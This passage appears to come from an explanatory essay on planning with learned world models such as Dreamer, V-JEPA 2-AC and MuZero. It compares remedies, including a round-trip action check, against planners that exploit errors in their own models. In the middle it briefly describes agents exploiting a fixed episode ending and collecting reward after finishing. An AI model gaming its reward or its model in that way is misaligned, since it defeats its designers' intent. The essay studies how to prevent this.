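| Remedy | Success of the final plan |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search at its best round | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Check the actions against the predicted states | 76% |

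The most successful remedy is their own round-trip check. A small network looks at two successive predicted states and estimates the action that would connect them. If the plan calls for a push of 10 units but the predicted states look like the result of a push of 5, the mismatch counts against the plan. Because the check compares a plan with its own prediction, it doesn't rely on disagreement between models, which can't reveal an error they all share. It added at most 3.1% to planning time. In planners that rarely lost a solved problem, it gave no significant gain, and in one of them success fell from 67% to 52%.

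Frequent replanning also helps, though it helps little when even one bad plan is unacceptable. When the agent could observe the world again and make a second plan, the ordinary planner solved 88% of the Wall problems and the planner with the check solved 89%. That protocol also stopped each search after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorated.

Other designers limit what the agent can do with the model. V-JEPA 2-AC's designers restricted each movement to about 13 centimetres, because the model's training data contained few larger ones. Dreamer 4's training penalises departures from the behaviour it learned from human players. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) randomly varies the length of imagined episodes so that the agent can't exploit a fixed ending. *Dream to Remember* (2026) ends an imagined episode once a classifier is over 90% confident of success, which stops the agent from collecting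 reward after it has finished. The researchers trained no reward model for a second world model, because they judged that world model too inaccurate for optimising a policy inside it.

The model can also learn from the agent's mistakes. In an interview on TalkRL, Hafner explained that earlier Dreamers trained in imagination but then returned to the real environment, where new data corrected the model's errors. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that this matters because a simulator that isn't updated fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. Dreamer 4 gave up this correction to learn entirely from recordings. A hospital robot would face the same choice, since collecting the data that corrects its model might injure a patient.

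### One model in place of a mixture

AIXI's mixture contains every program, so if the world is computable, some program in it matches the world exactly. Dreamer uses a single network instead of a mixture. DreamerV3 samples its latent codes at random, so it can represent uncertainty about the current state, but it has no alternative dynamics to use if the ones it learned are wrong. Hibbard's agent also relies on a single program, but it chooses that program from a class that includes every finite stochastic program. A network's designers fix its structure in advance, and its weights are whichever ones training reaches. An ensemble of five predictors with a penalty for disagreement is a crude substitute for a mixture, because evidence doesn't raise the weight of the better predictors.

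The network may not represent the parts of the world that a utility function needs. Dreamer 4's world model stays consistent only over its context of 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change in its predictions. A utility function that valued the contents of a chest might have nothing to refer to ten seconds after the player closes the chest, even though it would still exist in the game.

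An ideal agent that plans with its own mixture can't do worse, by its own beliefs, if it considers more plans. For a trained agent, the effect depends on how accurate its model is. In Go, MuZero planned as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with the true rules, even when it searched for 10 seconds per move after training with about 0.1 seconds. In Atari games, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulated futures per move. On the Wall task, doubling the search from 30 rounds to 60 reduced the success rate from 39% to 28%.
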